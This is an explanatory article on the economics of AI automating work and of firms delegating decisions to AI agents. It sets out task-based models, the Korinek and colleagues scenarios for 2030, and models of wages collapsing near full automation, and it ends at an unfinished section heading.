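# Mass automation of jobs and the delegation of business decisions to AI: economic models, evidence and the position of workers

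## Two separate changes: machines doing the work and machines making the decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change working life in two ways that people often treat as one. AI systems could do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Firms could also let AI systems make the decisions that managers now make, such as what to buy, whom to hire and how much to charge. The two changes can happen together or separately. Automating work mostly affects output, wages and who receives income, while handing over decisions mostly affects who controls a firm and who answers for its mistakes.

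People worried about machines doing the work long before they worried about machines making the decisions. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary, and that a fifteen-hour week might one day spread the remaining work among more people. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, was more pessimistic in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). He expected the human role in production to shrink in the same way that the role of horses in farming shrank until tractors had replaced them all.

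Most economists rejected the comparison, arguing that cheaper goods raise demand, that new kinds of work appear, and that people always keep a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which they lag machines the least. The following decades supported them more than Leontief. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) found no steady rise in US unemployment after 1982, though it did find dislocated workers and more unequal wages. Demand for horses also held up for a long time. According to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, railways wiped out coach services on competing routes but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine could then replace horses at nearly everything, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85 percent below its peak. Comparative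 advantage didn't save horses, because their work was worth less than it cost to keep them. The appearance of new work is therefore a pattern from a period when machines replaced people at only some tasks, and it isn't guaranteed to continue.

### One job, many tasks

Economists who model automation usually start with tasks, which are single types of work, and treat a job as a bundle of them. A purchasing manager, for example, oversees what an organisation buys. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Purchasing Managers, Buyers, and Purchasing Agents*, counted about 83,500 purchasing managers in 2024, with median pay of $139,510. *Purchasing Managers*, an older summary from the US occupational database O*NET, divides the job into ten entries, which include finding and interviewing vendors, processing purchase orders, keeping records of deliveries, negotiating contracts, settling disputes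 with suppliers, hiring staff and writing the purchasing rules. Machines will probably become good at these tasks at different times.

AI can even spread gradually within a single task. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separates a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, such as one contract review. Suppose a purchasing department reviews 100 contracts a month. If software handles 40 of them and no employee reads those, these reviews are automated. If a buyer reviews the other 60 in half the time because an AI system marks the unusual clauses, those reviews are augmented. The cost of a review may fall by the same amount either way, but the money from automated reviews goes to the owners of the software and computers, while a worker still earns it on the augmented ones.

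Augmentation can still threaten workers' jobs. If each review takes half as long and a department doesn't want more reviews, it needs fewer reviewers.

Automation can also create new tasks. Someone may have to test the contract software, or deal with suppliers who dispute its reading of a clause. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement of labour and argue that it always raises the demand for workers. They conclude from industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because machines had displaced workers faster, new tasks had offset less of that displacement, and productivity had grown more slowly. New tasks therefore do not necessarily appear as fast as old ones disappear.

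### Capital, the labour share and substitution

Capital means machines, buildings, software and computing power that earn their owners a return. In Korinek and colleagues' baseline, $100 of capital earns $11.50 a year. Of that, $5 covers wear and tear, and the owner keeps $6.50.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60 percent, so that $60 of every $100 of income is pay. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages. If output per worker rises from $100 to $150 while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, the average wage rises from $60 to $75.

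The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and economists estimate it from how buyers respond to prices. Suppose the cost of a contract review halves while the cost of visiting a supplier's factory stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm will want about 41 percent more reviews per visit, and its spending on reviews will fall relative to its spending on visits. With an elasticity of 2, it will want four times as many reviews per visit, and its relative spending on them will double. When the elasticity is below one, the tasks complement each other, and a larger share of spending goes to those that have not become cheaper.

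Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, which means that about half of the labour saved by augmentation goes back into doing more of the same task, and the other half has to move to other work. This value is somewhat doubtful because it is ultimately based on an estimate across only three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below one to above one.

An elasticity below one also makes bottleneck tasks possible, meaning tasks without which output cannot keep growing, however much there is of everything else. For example, if a firm will not sign with a supplier until a person has inspected the factory, it cannot add suppliers faster than its inspectors can visit them, however many cheap contract reviews it has.

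Pay also depends on bargaining. Suppose a purchasing manager's best alternative job pays $120,000, and her employer would be $170,000 a year worse off without her, before counting her salary. Each side's outside option is what it gets if they fail to agree. Hers is the other job, and the firm's is whatever it would do with her post vacant. Any salary between $120,000 and $170,000 leaves both better off than parting ways. Bargaining power is the ability to win a larger share of the $50,000 difference.

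### How a decision passes to AI

The manager's job contains something besides tasks. She has the authority to settle certain questions, such as which supplier gets a contract. This is a decision right, and it normally has limits (she may be free to commit $50,000 but not $5 million). A firm can pass such a right to an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as email, payments and code. It rarely has to do so all at once. With an order for cardboard packaging, the steps might go like this:

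1. AI informs. The system warns that stocks will run out in three weeks and lists what five suppliers charge.
2. AI recommends. It names a supplier and a quantity, and the manager places the order herself or ignores the advice.
3. AI acts after human approval. The agent prepares the order, and a named person must accept it before anything goes out.
4. AI acts and reports. The agent places the order, and the manager reads about it afterwards.
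5. AI acts and sets its own sub-goals. Told only to keep packaging costs down, the agent chooses whether to look for a new supplier, renegotiate delivery terms or change the size of the box.

Delegation begins when the AI agent acts and then reports what it did, because its choice takes effect without a person approving it first. Until then, a person has the right to decide, at least formally.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar scale based on the user's role. As the agent gains autonomy, the user goes from operator, who directs the agent, to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can only switch it off. Their central argument is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to get approval before every action, or let a weak one run unattended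 on a narrow job. Simple stock software, for example, has long reordered goods automatically whenever the count drops below a set number.

The paper also warns of rubber-stamping, where a person stops paying attention and approves everything. A manager who accepts 300 orders a day with one click each keeps only a nominal right to decide. To judge a real firm, one would therefore want to know how often the approver refuses and whether she has the time and information to do so, as well as whether an approval step exists.

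### Four combinations

The two changes overlap somewhat, since weighing up suppliers and choosing one is also work. But a firm can hand machines the work that goes into a decision without the authority to make it, or the reverse, so there are four possible arrangements.

In the most familiar case, neither change has gone far. The purchasing manager and her buyers do most of the work, with some help from AI, and they make the decisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected roughly this future. It expected 3 percent more purchasing managers in 2034 than in 2024, but noted that automation and AI may limit growth.

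A firm could instead automate most of the work and leave people in charge. Agents would find vendors, compare bids, draft contracts and chase late deliveries. The department would shrink to one manager, who reads the two or three best offers and signs. Heavy industry has looked a little like this for decades, with people running companies whose machines do most of the physical work. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) describes a new $450 million copper smelter that needed fewer than fifty workers per shift because machines did nearly all of the smelting.

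In the reverse case, AI makes the decisions and people carry out the work. In a shop, an AI agent might choose the stock, set the prices and write the rota, while human staff unload the van, fill the shelves and calm down customers. Developers have already tried versions of this in real shops. Using software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers is called algorithmic management, and it requires no robots. This arrangement could become common if AI stays much better at office work than at physical work, as Korinek and colleagues assume it will up to 2030. Such a shop might employ as many people as before, but they would be managed by AI.

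Finally, both changes could happen together. AI agents would buy, price and schedule, while machines would make, pack and deliver. People would remain as customers and owners. The profits would still go to shareholders, because a firm that lets AI make decisions does not give it a right to the firm's income.

An argument about machines doing the work need not apply to machines making the decisions. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, management is one of the cognitive occupations, alongside professional, sales and office work, and AI performs some share of its tasks. The model has no variable for whether a person approves the result, so the path of wages is the same either way, unless approval slows the work enough to reduce what the firm gains from AI. Conversely, knowing that a firm had moved every purchasing decision to an AI agent would not be enough for an economist to predict the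 pay of its warehouse staff.

The two changes are linked, but each needs its own argument. The most obvious link is speed. If agents can draft a thousand orders an hour and a person must accept each one, the person becomes the bottleneck and the firm has a reason to drop the approval. Whether it should depends on what a bad order costs and who pays for it, and evidence about how well AI drafts orders doesn't answer either question.

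### Scenarios and forecasts

Much of the economics of advanced AI consists of scenarios. A scenario describes what would follow if AI could do a certain amount by a certain date and the economy worked in a certain way, whereas a forecast is a claim that something will happen, or about how likely it is. Korinek and colleagues work through three scenarios for 2030, from modest to extreme, and attach no probabilities to them. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Governments also use scenarios to test policies, as UK civil servants have done with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, and this makes sense even when nobody involved thinks a scenario likely.

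Writers sometimes conflate the two changes. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) treats two rival views, that AI is a normal technology and that it will displace workers on a huge scale, as earlier and later stages of the same transition. This helps stop the two camps talking past each other, but it is also a forecast that the later stage will come.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews what would follow if machines could do essentially all work. Once production is fully automated, so that machines can build more machines, growth rises dramatically and the labour share falls. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are. These claims are conditional, so a reader who thinks full automation is a century off can still accept them. To dispute them, she would have to find a fault in the reasoning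 that leads from full automation to these results.

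## How automating part of the work changes output, pay and the split of income

Automation makes goods cheaper to produce, but it also takes tasks away from people who were paid to do them. In his survey of the research, the economist Pascual Restrepo calls these the productivity effect and the displacement effect. Economists use task-based models to work out their combined effect. Restrepo finds wide support for the models' predictions, though more for the direction of the effects than for their size.

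The idea goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described an economy in which either workers or machines can perform each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo extended it to include the new tasks that automation can create. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a version for AI in the United States up to 2030.

Their publisher, The Anthropic Institute, is part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and some of their starting values come from data on how people use Claude. A company that sells AI has reasons to describe it as powerful, and perhaps to describe the harm to workers as manageable. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The paper sets out every equation and input, so readers can check the results or substitute their own numbers.

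### Each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply

Suppose a buyer earns $50 an hour and takes two hours to review a contract, so a review costs $100. If a firm can rent software and computing power to do the same review for $64, it will automate the review. If the rental price of computing then doubles, raising the cost to $128, the firm will go back to the buyer. In general, firms compare the wage divided by how much a worker gets done with the rental price of a machine divided by how much it gets done, and choose whichever is lower.

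Korinek and colleagues describe the spread of AI with three numbers:

- *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by what employers pay for it.
- *d* is the share of instances of those tasks that firms actually perform with AI.
- *a* is the fall in the cost of each of those instances, measured in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means that the cost falls by about 36 percent, as in the contract example.

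Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of all work that AI performs or helps with. A very capable AI that few firms use can therefore have the same effect as a weaker one that most firms use. Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

The gain in productivity is then approximately:

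productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The 0.6 is the labour share, which is included because AI is cutting the cost of tasks that people perform, and those tasks make up 60 percent of all costs. The formula applies Hulten's theorem, a result from the 1970s, by adding up the cost savings across the economy and weighting each by its share of total spending.

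In the paper's worked example, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it on 40 percent of the instances, and *a* is 0.45. AI then performs 12 percent of all work, and productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. The exact answer is 2.9 percent, and the formula becomes less accurate as the gains get larger.

The choice between automating and augmenting work does not enter the formula, though it does affect who gets the money.

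### Why pay can rise while the labour share falls

Workers and owners of capital divide the whole productivity gain between them. With a labour share of 60 percent, the split is approximately:

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ productivity gain

Suppose first that investors will supply as many machines and data centres as firms want without asking for a higher return. The rental price of capital then stays the same. Competition forces firms to pass their savings on as lower prices, so every wage buys more and workers receive the entire gain. In the worked example, the average wage rises by 5.5 percent even though machines have taken over some of the workers' tasks, provided that the displaced workers find other work.

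The wage depends on how much money automation saves, but the fall in the labour share depends mostly on how much work moves to machines. If the software could review the contract for $99 instead of $64, automating the review would still move the whole $100 out of wages, but the economy would save only $1.

The effect on the labour share can also be worked out by hand. Suppose that three quarters of the AI work in the example is automated, and that one new task for people appears for every four that AI automates. The net loss of tasks is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12, or 6.75 percent of what people used to do, which takes about 4 percentage points off a labour share of 60 percent. Two smaller effects nearly cancel each other out. The tasks people keep become relatively expensive, and because tasks complement each other, buyers spend a larger share of their money on them, which adds back 1.2 points.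 More expensive capital takes away 0.9 points, leaving a labour share of about 56 percent.

### When capital is scarce

In practice, capital becomes more expensive, because automation needs a lot of it and investors take time to build it. Each 1 percent rise in its rental price lowers the wage by about two thirds of a percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. In the worked example, the rental price then rises by 4.6 percent, and the wage rises by 1.9 percent instead of 5.5 percent.

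Wages can even fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. If AI in the worked example cut the cost of a task by about 10 percent instead of 36, with everything else unchanged, the paper's approximate formulas would give an average wage nearly 2 percent lower than without AI, although output would rise by about 6 percent. The wage falls because firms compete for scarce capital to automate tasks, which drives up the price of capital, and the small savings don't make up for that increase. Very productive automation is therefore better for the average wage than mediocre automation that replaces the same amount of work.

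In standard economic models, this problem disappears in the long run because investors keep adding machines until the return on them falls back to its usual level. That can take decades, so it does little for workers who lose their jobs in the meantime.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The analysis so far has assumed that displaced workers move straight into other work. To study unemployment, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The first works in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can take over tasks only in these occupations. The second group includes everyone else, from electricians to care assistants. People who lose a cognitive job can look for work in either group, but they search much less effectively outside their own. Wages in cognitive occupations also adjust slowly, closing about half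 the gap to their new level each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime.

The scenarios differ in how far AI spreads and in how disruptive it is for workers:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks performed with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work performed with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
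| Fall in cost per instance (*a*) | 26% (0.30) | 36% (0.45) | 55% (0.80) |
| Share of AI work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and firms used it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions, some of them based on data. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat app look like automation, as does about three quarters of the use of Claude through other companies' software. The 90 percent value represents a world in which AI agents are normal. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation until 2017.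 The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which has no precedent in that record.

These assumptions lead to the following results at the start of 2030. Changes in GDP, pay and income are relative to an economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
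| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total labour income | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The substantial scenario uses the values from the worked example, yet GDP rises by 8.3 percent while productivity rises by only about 3 percent. Most of the difference arises because firms have 14 percent more capital than they would have had without AI, which adds about 5 percent to output. The labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays well within its normal range.

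Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Weak effects in the data for 2026 are therefore compatible with all three.

### Where the money goes in the extreme scenario

Suppose the US economy without AI would have produced $100 in 2030, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, it produces $132 instead. Workers receive 45 percent of that, still about $60. Owners of capital receive 55 percent, or nearly $73, which is 81 percent more than without AI.

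The 81 percent rise in income from capital comes from having 56 percent more capital than there would have been without AI, with each unit renting for about 16 percent more. Someone who already owned $100 of capital and added nothing would gain less. Her yearly return, after wear and tear, would rise 28 percent, from $6.50 to $8.30. The rest of the increase goes to whoever pays for the new machines and data centres, and some of it only covers the cost of replacing them as they wear out.

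The average wage rises by 9.7 percent, but this average covers only people who have jobs. With unemployment at 11.9 percent, about 8 percent fewer people earn a wage, so total labour income hardly changes.

Workers' $60 is also divided very differently. Cognitive occupations receive about $26 instead of $37, because they have fewer jobs and each pays less. Nearly all of the difference goes to other occupations. Physical work becomes a bottleneck. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, developers can start more projects, and they need more builders. Few office workers can retrain as electricians within a year or two, so the wages of existing electricians rise sharply.

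Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without automation. The economy could afford this, since its total gain is almost three times these workers' loss, but nothing in the model makes the transfer happen.

### How the same formula gives a low estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the same reasoning to reach one of the best-known low estimates. He multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. By his figures, firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, cutting their labour costs on those tasks by about 27 percent. He concluded that productivity would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

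With those inputs, the formula of Korinek and colleagues gives an effect on GDP of about 0.7 percent, the same as in their modest scenario. In their extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of work instead of 4 percent, and *a* is 0.80 instead of 0.30. The product of the inputs is twenty times as large, and so is the effect on GDP. The disagreement between Acemoglu and people who expect a transformed economy can therefore be almost entirely about the inputs rather than the formula.

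Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of early AI chatbots and image-recognition systems, which were much less capable than the AI agents of 2026. A low estimate now depends more on the argument that adoption will be slow, which is still a serious one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that he expects AI to become extremely good but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think.

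### Which assumptions matter most

The supply of capital can decide whether the average wage rises or falls. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would end up 9.7 percent higher than without AI if a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brought 3 percent more capital. If it brought only 1 percent more, the wage would end up 9.2 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at the old price, it would be 30 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues chose the 3 percent figure by halving a long-run estimate by other economists. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than this figure implies, but argue that much of the new capital would be computing power, which investors around the world can finance and build in a year or two.

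Capital might also be scarcer than they assume, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now. Investors in an economy growing by 15 percent a year might therefore demand a far higher return. The model leaves this out, and the authors acknowledge that including it could raise the return to capital substantially. A higher return would leave less for wages.

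The share of AI work that is automated and the number of new tasks largely determine the fall in the labour share. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of all work. If half of that is automated and one new task appears for every two that people lose, displacement lowers the labour share by about 1.8 percentage points. If 90 percent is automated and no new tasks appear, displacement lowers it by about 6.5 points. Productivity rises by 3 percent in both cases.

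Several pessimistic assumptions together can make workers lose out even if AI isn't extraordinarily powerful. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's assumptions about AI's spread and cost savings with the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and job searches, and also assumed that capital was scarce. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers as a whole lost income equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would have used up 84 percent of the gain.

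Korinek and colleagues rerun their scenarios with different values for the supply of capital and the speed of wage changes, but keep the elasticity of substitution fixed at 0.5. If it were above one, demand for augmented tasks would grow faster than the labour needed for each one shrank, and firms would hire more people to do them instead of fewer. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the draft doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

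The assumptions about job searches and wages mostly affect whether workers face lower pay or unemployment. If cognitive wages could adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, they would fall by 42 percent and hardly anyone would be out of work for long. If they adjusted very slowly, they would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. How easily people can change occupation is also uncertain. In past data on unemployed people who found work, 28 percent of sales and office workers took jobs outside cognitive work, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals.

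The model probably understates how much displaced workers lose, because an accountant who becomes an electrician in the model earns an electrician's full wage immediately. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is robotics. It covers AI's effects only on cognitive tasks, which is largely why it stops in 2030. In the extreme scenario, the 34 percent pay rise for other occupations depends on machines not learning to do that work too. Korinek and colleagues also stop well before AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024) study that more distant case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital.

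The model also leaves out recessions, in which laid-off workers cause further layoffs by spending less. This could make unemployment considerably worse. Nor does the model include financial crises or political responses, such as a government taxing the gains, retraining workers or slowing the spread of AI.

Other omissions might make the results too cautious. AI speeds up research in the model only because a richer economy has a larger research budget, and even in the extreme scenario this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Research never makes AI better at automating work, except through the cost savings assumed at the start. More than one reviewer thought this could underestimate technological progress. The model also leaves out improvements in machines already in use before 2024, which could help sustain the labour share.

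The reviewers also disagreed about the range. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the available data.

### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also ran their model using the public's expectations. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for them. It asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

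Fifty-two percent of respondents thought that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, though 40 percent said it would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do and thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job.

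The researchers then put each person's answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views consistent with the extreme scenario.

The results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The other inputs, including the supply of capital and the number of new tasks, came from the substantial scenario. The survey did not ask people to forecast GDP or unemployment, so these results are not the public's own forecasts of either.

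The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Based on the list of eight tasks, the median person in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but the figure fell to 27 percent when the same group was asked about their own working hours. If the lower figure applied to everyone, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

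## What happens to wages as the last tasks become automatable

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay rises for electricians and care assistants only because the AI in the model can't do physical work. Other economists have modelled what would happen to pay if machines could do that work too. In several of their models, wages rise through most of the automation process and fall only near the end, so a long period of rising pay would not show that workers were safe from a later fall.

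### Why the wage can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks, starting with those that need the least computing power. People can always do every task.

In a limiting case of their model, output requires every task in fixed proportion, so more contract reviews are useless without more factory visits. An example economy has one worker and four machines (one unit of labour and four of capital). A worker and a machine are equally good at any task machines can do, and a worker doing every task alone produces 1 unit of output.

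If machines can do half of the tasks, the worker can spend all her time on the other half and get twice as much of each one done. Output is then 2. The machines could support an output of 8, so most of them stand idle, and an extra machine would add nothing. Competition between their owners drives the rental price to zero, and the worker receives the whole output. Up to a certain point, her wage is:

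wage = 1 / (1 − share of tasks that machines can do)

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 79% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| More than 80% | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Past 80 percent, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the worker could do enough of the remaining tenth for an output of 10, but the four machines could do enough of the other nine tenths for an output of only 4.4. She therefore spends part of her time on tasks that machines also do. An extra hour of her work is now worth the same as an extra hour of machine time, so she earns what a machine earns. Output has risen slightly, while her wage has fallen by almost 80 percent.

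The threshold equals capital divided by capital plus labour, here 4/5. Korinek and Suh prove that it doesn't depend on how easily one task makes up for another, though this does affect how abruptly the wage falls. With ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, the wage peaks when machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. It has fallen about 85 percent from that peak by the time they can do 91 percent.

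Further automation would probably still raise wages in the United States. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call the initial rise in wages a robust result. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model where the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that a further fall in the US labour share would raise the average wage. But this is weak reassurance about the long run, because in the example above the wage is also highest just before it collapses.

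How far the wage would fall is less certain. It ends at 1 only because the model treats a worker and a machine as equally good at automatable tasks. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data on pay and output also fit versions of the model in which a worker is worth more or less than a unit of capital once machines can do everything. The final wage could therefore be higher or lower than 1.

### The race between automation and investment

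More capital raises the threshold. With nine machines per worker it is 90 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent. Suppose machines can do 85 percent of tasks. With four machines per worker, there are too few to do all of those tasks, so the worker does some of them herself and her wage is 1. If investors build five more machines per worker, the machines can do all the automatable tasks, the worker does only the tasks that machines can't, and her wage rises to 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

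Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Without any investment, wages eventually lose all their gains, both in Korinek and Suh's model and in simulations in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026).

Korinek and Suh also calculate how the speed of automation affects wages if some tasks always remain for people. With the values in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If the set of human tasks shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up with automation, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. These rates aren't estimates for a real economy, since they assume that once machines do nearly everything, each unit of capital produces half its own value every year.

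If machines can do every task, saving to build more of them doesn't raise wages. In the example, the wage is 1 with either four machines or four thousand.

The simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks, and they give very different results:

- If the remaining human tasks shrink by 1 percent a year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, much as they have over the past century.
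- If machines learn everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
- If machines learn everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly learns a large share of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated.

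A government could slow automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who cared only about wage growth would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing, but output would eventually be only a small fraction of what full automation would have allowed.

For simplicity, Korinek and Suh assume one representative household that owns all the capital and does all the saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) separates workers' savings from owners' savings. Workers' savings pay for part of the early investment in automation, so automation that lowers workers' incomes can also reduce the funds for building more machines. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which income from machines alone can finance further automation "breakaway". They also find that, close to full automation, total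 labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, even if average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises, so a healthy average wage could be misleading.

### A wage set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also concludes that workers' wages end up matching the income generated by the machines that could replace them, but he is more optimistic about what this means. (He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) He assumes the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do any valuable work with enough computing power, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. He also assumes computing power keeps growing without limit.

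Restrepo separates bottleneck work from what he calls supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

He argues that computers will eventually do all of the bottleneck work. Suppose people kept deliveries for themselves while computers did everything else. The computers' output would keep growing while the number of deliveries did not, so the price of a delivery would rise until it was worth using computing power for deliveries too. Comparative advantage generally doesn't lead both trading partners to specialise completely when one is much larger than the other. The larger one has to make some of both products, because the smaller one can't supply enough.

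People may keep some supplementary work because its price never rises enough to justify using computers. For the same reason, wages for this work can't keep rising forever. If pay in hospitality, for example, rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do the job, firms would automate it.

A worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace her, and in bottleneck work it equals that cost. Suppose the computing power needed to replace a purchasing manager in bottleneck work rents for $80,000 a year, so she earns $80,000. If the economy has 100 workers like her, they earn $8 million in total. If the owners of its computing power earn another $8 million, the labour share of income is 50 percent. If the stock of computing power then grows a hundredfold at the same rental price, its owners earn $800 million and the labour share falls to about 1 percent, though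 each worker still earns $80,000. The labour share tends to zero as computing power grows without limit, even if wages never fall.

Well before full automation, labour's share of income can also fall while wages rise. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this happens whenever the elasticity of substitution is between one and about three.

An individual worker's wage can still fall sharply. If software improved only at the purchasing manager's job, and could do it with a quarter of the computing power it needs now, her wage would fall to $20,000 unless she found other work.

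Restrepo argues that workers' total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. They must therefore earn at least as much outside.

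This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one without computers. In the example with four machines, the wage was 1 before any automation and 1 after the collapse, so it never fell below its starting level. But partial automation had raised it to nearly 5, and people working near that peak would still lose most of their wage.

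Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such falls. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as software can do it, and wages jump. Workers whose skills are still irreplaceable earn a premium, which they lose all at once when software becomes able to do the last of their tasks.

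### Land, tools and automated research

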